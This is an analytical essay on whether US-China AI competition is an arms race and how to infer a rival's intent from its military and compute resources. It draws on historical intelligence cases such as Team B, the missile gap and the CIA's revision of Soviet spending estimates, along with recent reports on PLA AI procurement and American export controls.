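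Researchers can try to compare rivalries that were equally dangerous to begin with, but they cannot measure danger directly, so they rely on signs such as past disputes or contested territory. Most now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether the races cause wars or are only a symptom of something else.

An arms race can help in judging intent even if it is only a symptom of a rivalry. In the invented example, a race is four times as likely in a dangerous rivalry as in a mild one, so seeing a race should raise an observer's belief that the rivalry is dangerous from 50% to 80%. The observer still can't tell which of the two countries is hostile, or whether either is, because two frightened governments with a disputed border would also count as a dangerous rivalry.

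### Is competition in AI an arms race?

Scholars mostly do not compare the AI competition between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race, though politicians and journalists often do. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. The main reason, which Hatz takes from Matthijs Maas, is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear warhead is only a weapon.

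Maas, Edward Geist, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth all accept that military applications of AI could form an arms race within the wider competition. On this view, an observer measuring the arms race should count autonomous drones and targeting systems but not the data centres used for chatbots and advertising. Separating the two is hard in practice because military and commercial systems can run on the same chips.

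Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that arms-race dynamics in military AI are already observable, with battle-tested capabilities now spreading between countries. They expect smaller wars to speed this up, since armies learn what works from each war. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were under way, the most since records began in 1946. Their probabilities concern the direction of change, not its size. They think the effect on the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

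The case for calling the whole competition an arms race depends on whether a sufficiently capable general AI system would give its owner a decisive advantage over every rival. If it would, the general model itself is the most important military asset, and the distinction between civilian and military AI matters much less. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay by Eric Drexler, accepts that AI could eventually produce enormous military asymmetries but argues that this makes racing reckless, because nobody can be confident of winning and a nuclear power that believed it was losing might do something desperate. It also warns that hedging one government considers sensible can look like aggression to another.

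Rendall and colleagues share the worry about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but doubt that one has begun. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear race, and they see little public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence first. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip exports. A government determined to win would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up, though it might do so for the revenue.

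A dispute like this is partly about words. Several works in Hatz's review use the term "technology race" instead, which describes fierce competition without implying that the product is a weapon. But the definition of an arms race also includes the factual claim that each side is building because the other is, which is open to evidence. If American companies would have bought nearly as many chips without Chinese AI, because they were competing with each other, then most of the American build-up is not a reaction to China. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without China, but they can look for changes in spending after a rival's breakthrough, or for projects that make sense only as a response to one.

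### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues describe what they call the triple risk of an AI race. Two of the risks are familiar from earlier races. A country may lose, since at most one can win, and the winner may not be the United States. A race may also start a war by encouraging governments to automate nuclear decisions, making them unsure who is stronger, or adding to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

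The third risk is that people lose control of the AI. Developing a powerful system without regard for safety is faster than developing one that reliably does what its makers want. Racing leaves less time for safety work, makes it harder for rivals to share results, and rewards whoever takes the most risks. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one and releasing it, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did.

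Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued in 2024 that the United States should race hard, because a healthy lead would allow it to slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. This is reasonable if the leader can tell when that moment has come and is willing to give up part of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would be willing, since the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would have the right aims. They also note that the plan requires China not to attack first.

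None of these three outcomes requires a hostile government. Two countries that wanted only to be safe could produce any of them.

### How calling it a race can help produce one

Jervis uses a story from Rousseau to explain how such countries might reason their way into competing. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects someone else to leave will chase a rabbit instead.

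In the version for two states, suppose each values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. A state that sees a 60% chance that its rival will hold back expects 2.8 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it holds back. If it comes to see only a 40% chance, it expects 2.2 from holding back and 2.4 from racing, so it races, even though it values each outcome the same as before.

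Fear of a decisive advantage makes restraint much harder. If falling behind would be a catastrophe, scored at −6 instead of 1, a state needs to be about 89% sure that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. A government that would most like to win alone does not need to judge its rival's intentions, because it gains by racing whatever its rival does. Rendall's third risk, that a country may lose control of its own system, reduces the gain from winning alone and so makes mutual restraint look better by comparison.

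Announcing a race changes the probabilities in this calculation. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI of human-level generality, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. A Chinese official who reads such statements has reason to think American restraint less likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may then feel compelled to race even if it isn't doing so now. This mechanism is plausible but hasn't yet been observed, and it is no reason to avoid the word "race" if both sides are already racing.

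The language of racing can also lead a government's own officials to overlook restraint as an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. On that comparison, building had the theoretical advantage. The memorandum never mentioned that both might choose not to build. It also described the advantage from a railway as defensive if Britain had it and offensive if Russia did.

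A declared race weakens some of the evidence of intent. Suppose China launched a crash programme to build superintelligence, and that in calm conditions 90% of hostile governments would do this but only 20% of others. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that China was hostile should raise that estimate to 53%. But if the United States had already announced that it was racing to dominate, perhaps 80% of governments with no hostile aims would launch the programme out of fear. The observer should then raise the estimate only to 22%.

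## How well did governments read intent from military capabilities in the past?

In the 1930s and during the Cold War, Western governments had to judge the intentions of rivals that were building up their forces. Historians can now read many of these governments' secret papers, which show what evidence officials relied on. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to study three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration's view of it from 1985 to 1988.

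The study tests three theses about how observers judge an adversary's intentions. The capabilities thesis is that they look at changes in its forces. The behaviour thesis is that they look at costly actions other than arming, such as invading a neighbour or signing a binding treaty. Yarhi-Milo's own "selective attention" thesis is that leaders and intelligence agencies look at different evidence. Leaders trust evidence that is vivid or fits what they already believe, especially their own meetings with foreign leaders, while agencies trust the evidence they know best, which is usually about weapons.

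The theses differ on when observers should change their minds about a rival and what reasons they should give. For example, observers who judge by behaviour should think better of a rival when it signs an arms control treaty, while those who judge by capabilities should do so only when it scraps the weapons. Yarhi-Milo checked the timing and the stated reasons, and found that in all three cases the agencies relied mostly on military inventories, while the leaders relied mostly on behaviour and personal impressions.

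### What leaders and agencies looked at

In the Carter years, American officials agreed that Soviet forces were growing. They expected that by 1980 or 1981 the Soviet Union could destroy about four-fifths of the silos holding America's Minuteman missiles. Yet neither President Carter nor his two main foreign policy advisers cited the build-up as a reason for their view of Soviet intentions. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser and the most hawkish of the three, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, with no mention of military capabilities. In another report, Brzezinski wrote that Soviet programmes went beyond what deterrence required, that he did not know why, and that the added capability affected American security anyway. He therefore saw the capability as something to guard against, even though he did not treat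 it as proof of intent.

American leaders disagreed about Soviet intent even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter concluded that the Soviet Union was expansionist. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and thought they understood each other, so he took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, still thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic.

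The agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, but they all based their arguments on Soviet strength. Those that thought Soviet forces were stronger expected Soviet policy to be more aggressive.

Under Reagan, this habit made the agencies slow to notice that Soviet goals had changed. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds about those goals by mid-1988, after Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed competitive elections. Reagan also gave great weight to his four summit meetings with Gorbachev. The agencies, which still saw the Soviet Union modernising its forces, did not revise their estimates of its goals until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they published an estimate that still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. A government can change its aims in months but takes years to dismantle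 an army, so anyone who judges by weapons will tend to learn late that a rival has become less hostile.

Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the estimates. Analysts sometimes assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those forces as evidence of Soviet intentions.

The study does not show that leaders judged intent better than agencies did. It does not assess who was right, because that would first require knowing what the Nazi and Soviet leaders believed they intended. The British evidence is thinner than the American, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the military chiefs rarely wrote about German aims.

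### German rearmament as a warning

The British case is the best argument for judging by capability. In September 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain came back from meeting Hitler with the impression that Hitler could be relied on to keep his word. In February 1939, Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, was still reporting that Hitler was not planning any adventures. Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia the following month.

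Officials who counted German forces were less easily reassured. By the autumn of 1936, the Chiefs of Staff, who headed Britain's armed services, saw that Germany was building for superiority, not just parity, and they came to see its intentions as more hostile. They reported late in 1937 that German generals were unlikely to think their army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939 or 1940. In November 1938, the British military attaché in Berlin forecast war for the autumn of 1939, when he expected the German army to be at its most efficient, and Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939.

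German rearmament also had features that made it better evidence of intent than most build-ups. It went beyond parity, and it broke the Treaty of Versailles. By early 1939, British military intelligence thought it was going faster than the German economy could sustain. Such a pace shows that a government is making sacrifices, but in the British report it was a reason for optimism about fighting Germany. It could equally have been a reason to expect war soon, since a government that cannot keep up the pace may prefer to fight before it has to slow down.

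British forecasts of German capability had serious weaknesses. In April 1938, the Chiefs of Staff judged that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, which was more than two years too late. They also assumed that Germany would wait until it was ready, although Hitler had already sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, months before British intelligence began to regard Germany's forces as superior. During the 1938 Sudetenland crisis, the Chiefs still believed that Germany did not want the whole of Czechoslovakia.

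Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, judged Hitler's intent better than either Chamberlain or the Chiefs. By mid-1934, when the Chiefs still ranked Germany as the weaker power, he had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in eastern Europe soon. His evidence was Germany's past conduct, the militarisation of German society, and what Hitler and other Germans wrote and said in public. The military figures were a useful corrective to Chamberlain's trust in private assurances, but Vansittart reached his conclusion without waiting for them.

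### Crowe on the German navy

In January 1907, Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, set out two explanations of German policy in his *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*. Germany might be deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and the seas, which would eventually threaten Britain's existence. Or it might have no such plan and just want more trade and influence wherever it could get them peacefully.

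Crowe noted that a strong navy would make sense for Germany under both explanations, so in Bayesian terms the fleet had a likelihood ratio of about 1. He looked for evidence of Germany's aims mainly in its conduct, and listed more than twenty years of quarrels over places such as Samoa, the Transvaal and China. The quarrels seemed hostile to him, but they did not fit a master plan very well. A government that meant to destroy British power would have stayed on good terms with Britain until it was ready to strike, and Germany had repeatedly antagonised Britain instead.

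Crowe decided that Britain did not have to choose between the explanations. A Germany with vague ambitions might adopt a deliberate plan at any time, and if it drifted into dominance, it would be as dangerous as if it had schemed to get there. He therefore recommended that Britain let Germany build what it liked and lay down two ships for every German one. He thought that trying to dictate the size of the German fleet would only encourage Germany to build, and that Britain should oppose Germany only when it harmed British or allied interests.

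Crowe recommended guarding against a capability without claiming to know the intent behind it. But he also blamed Germany entirely for its quarrels with Britain and compared its behaviour to that of a professional blackmailer. Classics of Strategy quotes his advice that Britain should show "unbending determination" in upholding its rights everywhere. A minister who read the memorandum quickly could easily have thought it proved Germany's hostile intent, which Crowe had left unproven.

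Crowe also hoped that building two British ships for every German one would convince Germany that competing was hopeless. Germany sped up its building in 1908, but Britain was not then building at two to one, so the speedup does not show whether his plan would have worked. Scholars still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony before war began in 1914, so Crowe's refusal to base British policy on the answer looks sensible.

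### The missile gap

In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans then feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviets could have 500 by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

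Analysts had very few missiles to count, so they had to estimate how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and guess how many Soviet leaders would order. Air Force intelligence, which thought those leaders wanted decisive superiority, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Anyone who then cited the high figures as evidence that the Soviet Union wanted superiority was reasoning in the circular way that Yarhi-Milo describes.

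The national estimate of June 1961 put Soviet strength at 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, after studying new satellite photographs, analysts cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Even that was probably too high, since the Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful. But the same evidence supported their existing estimate of the medium-range missiles that could hit Western Europe.

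Although the Soviet Union had few missiles, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to coerce his rivals by pretending to have more. He encouraged the overestimates by boasting about missile production, and from 1958 he used threats to try to push Western troops out of Berlin. An American who learnt the true number of missiles therefore had good reason to feel safer, but little reason to think Khrushchev's intentions were any more peaceful.

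### Team B

In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts examine the same secret evidence as the government's analysts and write competing estimates. The best known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its organisers picked members known to consider the Soviet threat more serious than the official estimates did.

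Team B's main argument was about Soviet intent, although people often remember it for exaggerating Soviet weapons. Team B accused the official analysts of concentrating on hard data about weapons and assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Its members relied more on Soviet doctrine and history, and concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if one came.

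The 1976 Team B report's complaint about method was reasonable, but its own inferences were often weaker than those it criticised. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this might mean the system existed and had gone unnoticed. By that reasoning, no observation could lower the estimate of the threat, because finding a system and failing to find one would both count as evidence for it.

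Team B also forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it turned out to have fewer than half that number. Military plans made public after the Cold War offer some support for Team B's reading of Soviet doctrine, since they show the Soviet Union and its allies preparing to use nuclear weapons early and heavily. But such plans usually assumed that NATO had attacked first, so they are poor evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to start a war.

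### How the Soviet defence burden doubled

The CIA's revision of Soviet defence spending, also in 1976, is the most useful of these episodes for anyone judging intent from resources. The agency wanted to know the Soviet defence "burden", the share of national product that went to the military. Because the Soviet Union did not publish believable figures, analysts had to build up an estimate in four steps:

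1. Count the troops, weapons and military buildings.
2. Estimate what each item would cost in the United States, in dollars.
3. Convert the dollars into roubles, using a separate rate for each type of equipment. Most of these rates came from the prices of similar civilian goods.
4. Divide the total by the Soviet national product.

Much of the error came from the conversion into roubles. According to Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), the analysts' last full set of Soviet civilian prices dated from 1955, and they had been updating it for 20 years. In 1975, one analyst from the CIA and one from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, tried to obtain the Soviet government's own secret figures. The documents they brought back showed that the CIA's total for 1970 was only about half what it should have been.

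The magazine's figures, in billions of roubles, show how the estimate for 1975 changed. The row for weapons and construction is the totals minus the other rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Troop pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Maintenance and operating costs | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

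The estimated burden of Soviet defense spending rose from about 6% of national product to between 11 and 13%. Edward Proctor, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that Soviet military production was "about half as efficient as we thought". If lower efficiency fully explained the revision, the Soviet Union had the same tanks and missiles as previously estimated but had paid about twice as much for them.

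*The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* points out a problem with this explanation. If weapons cost twice as much as the agency had thought, spending on weapons and construction should have risen from 5.5 billion roubles to 11 billion, not 21 billion. The article suggests that the estimate changed twice. Early in 1975, before the Soviet documents arrived, a joint task force raised its estimate of the share going to weapons and construction from 20% to 40%, apparently because it thought the weapons were better or more numerous, and trimmed other items to keep the total burden at about 6%. Forty per cent of 27.5 billion is 11 billion, and doubling that for the higher costs gives 22 billion, close to the final figure.

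On this account, better or more numerous weapons explain part of the increase in the weapons estimate, but the later jump in the overall burden mostly reflected corrected costs. However, Business Week could not rule out that the agency had doubled its figures to match the documents without understanding much better how the Soviet Union spent the money.

### Weakness or resolve?

Suppose an observer counts a country's 1,000 tanks, believes they cost 1,000 units, and then learns that they cost 2,000. The army is no stronger. The observer might conclude that the country is weaker than it looked, because its factories are wasteful and its people are giving up more for the same defence, or that its leaders are more determined than they looked, because they were willing to pay twice as much.

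Both readings of the Soviet figure were available in the 1970s. William Proxmire, the senator whose subcommittee questioned the agencies, took the first, that the high burden was a problem more for the Soviet Union than for its rivals. He said that the Russians were "spending more and enjoying it less". Herbert Block, a State Department economist, thought the revision would also cut estimates of Soviet economic growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year.

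There was also a good argument for the second reading. Before the revision, the CIA had already judged in *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) that Soviet leaders did not act as though cost was a major factor in their military decisions. They funded defence well even when the economy slowed. The revision then showed that they were devoting more than twice as large a share of national product to defence as the United States was.

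The higher price is evidence that Soviet leaders valued their forces highly, but they might have paid it out of fear as readily as out of greed. They later used a computer model to warn them of an American attack, which suggests that at least some of them were very frightened.

The revision also changed the apparent trend in Soviet spending, which people often took as a sign of where Soviet policy was going.

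| Source of the estimate | Soviet defence burden | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| CIA before the revision | 12% in the mid-1950s, 6% in the mid-1970s | Falling |
| CIA after the revision | 11 to 13% from 1970 to 1975 | Flat or falling slightly |
| Former head of the DIA | 15% | Steady |
| Critics cited by Business Week | 8 to 9% in 1960, 14 to 15% in 1975 | Rising |

The estimate of 15% comes from Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a member of Team B, who told Proxmire that earlier estimates had been wrong and that the Soviet Union had consistently spent at that rate. The critics' series suggested that the Soviet Union had been giving the military higher priority while it talked of détente, the easing of tension with the West. The CIA's old series suggested the reverse. The choice between them depended on prices and statistics, but an observer who used the trend to judge Soviet sincerity would have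 reached opposite conclusions depending on the series.

Later CIA estimates supported a flat trend. *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* found that defence took an almost constant share of Soviet output from 1967 to 1977, at 11 to 12% or 12 to 13% depending on the definition. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) estimated that spending itself grew by 4 to 5% a year from 1970 to 1976, which is compatible with a constant share if the economy grew at about the same rate.

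The CIA also estimated what it would cost the United States to reproduce the Soviet forces. *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the Soviet total for 1976 about a third above American spending, and a later CIA paper that used 1983 prices put that year's gap at 50%. The method counted Soviet soldiers at American wages, so a pay rise for American troops would have made the Soviet Union appear to spend more. The dollar figures were meant to compare the size of the two military efforts, and the rouble burden to show the strain on the Soviet economy, but neither measured what Soviet leaders wanted.

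The CIA and the DIA eventually found that Soviet military growth had begun to slow at around the time alarm about it was rising. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, they agreed that the slowdown began in 1974, not 1976 as they had previously thought. They still disagreed about how fast weapons purchases were growing in the early 1980s, with the CIA estimating 1% a year and the DIA 3 to 4%.

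### Errors about forces and errors about aims

A government can be right about a rival's forces and wrong about its aims, or the other way round. Satellite photographs corrected much of the missile gap error within months, but Chamberlain could not have learned from photographs of German airfields whether Hitler would keep his promises. One kind of error can also lead to the other. In the 1980s, American agencies, which judged Soviet intentions by military strength, overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending. Yarhi-Milo thinks this contributed to their overstating Soviet hostility.

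American intelligence agencies became fairly good at counting Soviet weapons. George Tenet, a former CIA director, said that from the mid-1960s they knew roughly how many combat aircraft and warheads the Soviet Union had, and where. He added that they could never be as good at working out what Soviet leaders would do with them.

These episodes cannot show how often capability-based judgements fail, because they are famous partly for going wrong. Congressional committees and journalists investigate estimates that turn out to be off by half, but hardly anyone writes about correct ones. Suppose analysts make 200 estimates and get 20 badly wrong, and historians later write about 10 of the failures and 5 of the successes. Two-thirds of the estimates in the history books would be failures, although the analysts were badly wrong only a tenth of the time.

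Successful warnings are especially easy to miss. If a government sees a rival arming and deters an attack by strengthening its own defences, historians may be unable to tell whether the warning prevented a war or was a false alarm.

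## What do American and Chinese AI resources show about each country's aims?

Historians can check old estimates of Soviet aims against Soviet papers, but nobody outside the American and Chinese governments can yet check estimates of their AI aims this way. An observer can still ask how likely a piece of evidence is if a country wants to dominate others, and how likely it is if the country wants growth, security or prestige. Swapping the countries' names should not change the answer. An American who sees a bid for supremacy in China's data centres and ordinary business in the far larger American ones is relying on an existing belief about the two governments.

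National compute totals are poor evidence of a country's aims. The United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, so if a large stock of compute revealed a wish to dominate, it would implicate the United States more than China. Americans can fairly reply that private companies bought most of that compute to make money, but Alibaba and other Chinese companies can say the same. American export controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy, so China would be short of chips whether it wanted to rule Asia or only to improve its factories.

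The test can still give different results for the two countries, because they don't do the same things with AI.

### The case that China seeks dominance

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the plan's goal is for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), an analysis of Chinese industrial policy, says China wants to be the global leader by then, which would mean overtaking the United States. The government's financial commitments include an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a $138 billion fund for AI and other technologies.

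A government that wanted to dominate would almost certainly set a target like this, but one that wanted growth or prestige might well set one too. The financial goals that RAND reports seem aimed at economic growth: an AI industry worth $100 billion by 2030, and more than $1 trillion of extra value in other industries.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that develops the Claude models, bases its case on more than targets and money. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to lead in AI and already uses it to censor speech, control ethnic minorities and hack foreign companies and governments. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and the paper warns that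 powerful AI may remove that limit. It also says Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them.

The surveillance system in Xinjiang is the strongest part of this argument. A government with no wish to coerce anyone is very unlikely to build one like it, so it is strong evidence of intent to misuse AI. But it is evidence of China's conduct rather than its resources, and it did not require a lead in the most advanced models. It is also used on people who already live under Chinese rule. It should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that China would use AI to coerce foreigners, though it doesn't show a plan to do so.

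Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It wants the US government to tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which would hold back its competitors. This does not weaken the evidence from Xinjiang, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's claims. The paper's forecast that these measures could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months deserves more caution, because Anthropic would benefit if policymakers believed it and nobody can check it yet.

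The paper also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If the forecast is right, China will find it hard to dominate through scale, whatever its aims.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. That would make most sense if China were trying to build AGI first. The recommendation shows how seriously the commission took that possibility, but it is not further evidence of what China is doing.

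### What the Chinese military asks for

Military purchases should reveal more about a country's aims than national totals do. The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat* explains that armies have limited money, so their spending choices are strong clues to their strategy and intentions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has used this approach in two recent studies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

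*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The number of notices rose about 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study reports the increase as 16%.

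The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 that won at least two, close to three-quarters were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. This makes it harder to separate China's civilian AI from its military AI. It also gives American officials some reason to worry about chips sold to ordinary Chinese companies, though it does not show that those companies bought their chips for the army.

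The second study looked at what the PLA wanted. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals, the documents in which a buyer describes what it needs and invites companies to bid. The requests included:

- software to recognise submarines from sonar data and help torpedoes home in on their targets;
- algorithms to work out the orbits of satellites;
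- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away;
- tools that predict political events from news and social media;
- a library of fake video, audio and images in at least ten languages, with software to swap people's faces;
- portable systems for making deepfakes in Tibet.

The PLA seems especially keen to counter American strengths at sea and in space. Finding American submarines would help China invade Taiwan, but also protect its own coast and ships. The PLA's interest in software that supports commanders' decisions has a more mundane explanation, since it lacks confidence in its own officers. Many other requests were for weather, tide and fog forecasts.

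The fake-media library is harder to explain as defence. The PLA also asked for tools to detect deepfakes, and a collection of fakes would help to test them, but a detector does not require software that puts a chosen person's face into a new video. The request for Tibet is even stronger evidence of an intent to manipulate people, in this case inside China.

The records leave out classified purchases, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the products worked or whether the PLA adopted them. They found no requests for major weapons. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. In the requests about space, the Chinese word for "target" may just mean an object for a sensor to find.

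### How American resources look from Beijing

A Chinese official could build a similar case against the United States, and might well start with export controls. A country that cared only about growth would sell its best chips to anyone who could pay, but the United States has restricted sales to China, which has cost its own companies business. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, reports that Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025, Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of that market.

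US export controls on chips lose American companies sales, so a purely commercial motive is unlikely, but the aim could still be either security or dominance. The controls cover chips for hospitals and car factories as well as chips for the army, and a Chinese official could conclude from this breadth that the aim is to hold back China's whole economy. An American official could answer that the same chip can serve either purpose, so narrower controls would not keep it from the army. The United States might therefore have imposed much the same rules even if it wanted only security.

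American officials also talk about winning. Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) opens with clips in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the United States wants to keep its lead and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, went further by defining winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and software.

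Taken literally, that is a goal of commercial dominance, and a company could have the same goal without wishing anyone harm. But if every country depended on American technology, the US government could threaten to cut off access. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says on the Brookings podcast that Europeans already worry about this. China's leaders can see the danger of such dependence without believing that the United States plans to coerce them.

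Like the PLA, the Pentagon buys from commercial AI companies. Transformer reports contracts worth up to $10 billion for the software company Palantir and a $249 million deal for Scale AI. If buying from civilian companies is a sign of aggressive aims in China, it is also one in the United States.

Anthropic's paper could itself alarm a reader in Beijing because it presents an American lead as necessary for democracies to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". Transformer also describes a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that proposes a group of democracies offer authoritarian countries the economic benefits of AI if they become liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a stronger, AI-enhanced military. These are a company's proposals, not American policy, but foreign readers may not make the distinction.

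Xiao (2025) found that Chinese military researchers read AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. AlphaGo is a program from DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Google had good reasons to fund such research without any government plan, so the victory was very weak evidence of one. It was better evidence of capability, because it showed that machine learning could master a kind of strategic problem that had long seemed too hard. American commentators make the same mistake about intent when they treat every chip that a Chinese company owns as the Chinese government's.

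The 2024 commission's recommendation would probably worry Beijing more than AlphaGo did, because it came from an official body and proposed a state programme to reach AGI. But an advisory commission cannot commit the United States to anything, so Chinese analysts would learn more from whether Congress funded the programme.

### Factories or AGI?

Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, including in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, rather than to build AGI. Both the 2017 plan and a newer programme called "AI Plus" serve that purpose, and robots are a priority in China's latest five-year plan. RAND similarly finds that discussion of AI in Beijing is less abstract than in Washington and focuses on industrial uses.

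If they are right, the commission was proposing a race that the Chinese government was not trying to win. But both sources also describe non-economic aims. RAND says that Chinese leaders want AI to strengthen the armed forces, and Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long sought both defensive and offensive uses. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching AGI.

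The emphasis on factories may also reflect a shortage of chips. Chan says limited access to compute and capital is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and practical uses. A government that wanted dominance but could not buy enough chips might adopt much the same policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of governments in China's position that wanted growth would put factories first, and 60% of those that wanted dominance would. An observer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that China wanted dominance should then lower that estimate to about 14%, a real change but not a conclusive one.

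China's chip industry is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic points out that China's big state chip programmes began years before the export controls, so the controls cannot have caused them. Chan agrees that the effort goes back decades, and notes that in 2014 China set out to lead in all the major parts of the industry by 2030. But he says American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". This history suggests that China began out of ambition and sped up out of fear. It does not show what China would do with the chips, because a country that wanted only to be safe from sanctions would also want to make its own.

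Commercial ambition is a strong explanation for American spending too. According to Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in three years. The American companies expect to use what they build to sell services. The US government did not order this spending, although its officials now cite the result as a national lead.

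Edelman thinks the United States mostly uses the race with China to justify policies after the fact. He thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in China, where he sees a political and economic imperative behind it. This counts somewhat against the view that only Americans believe in the race.

### Who gains from the race story

American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race for years, often when they wanted something from the government. Transformer traces this back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to him that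 read "America Must Win the AI War".

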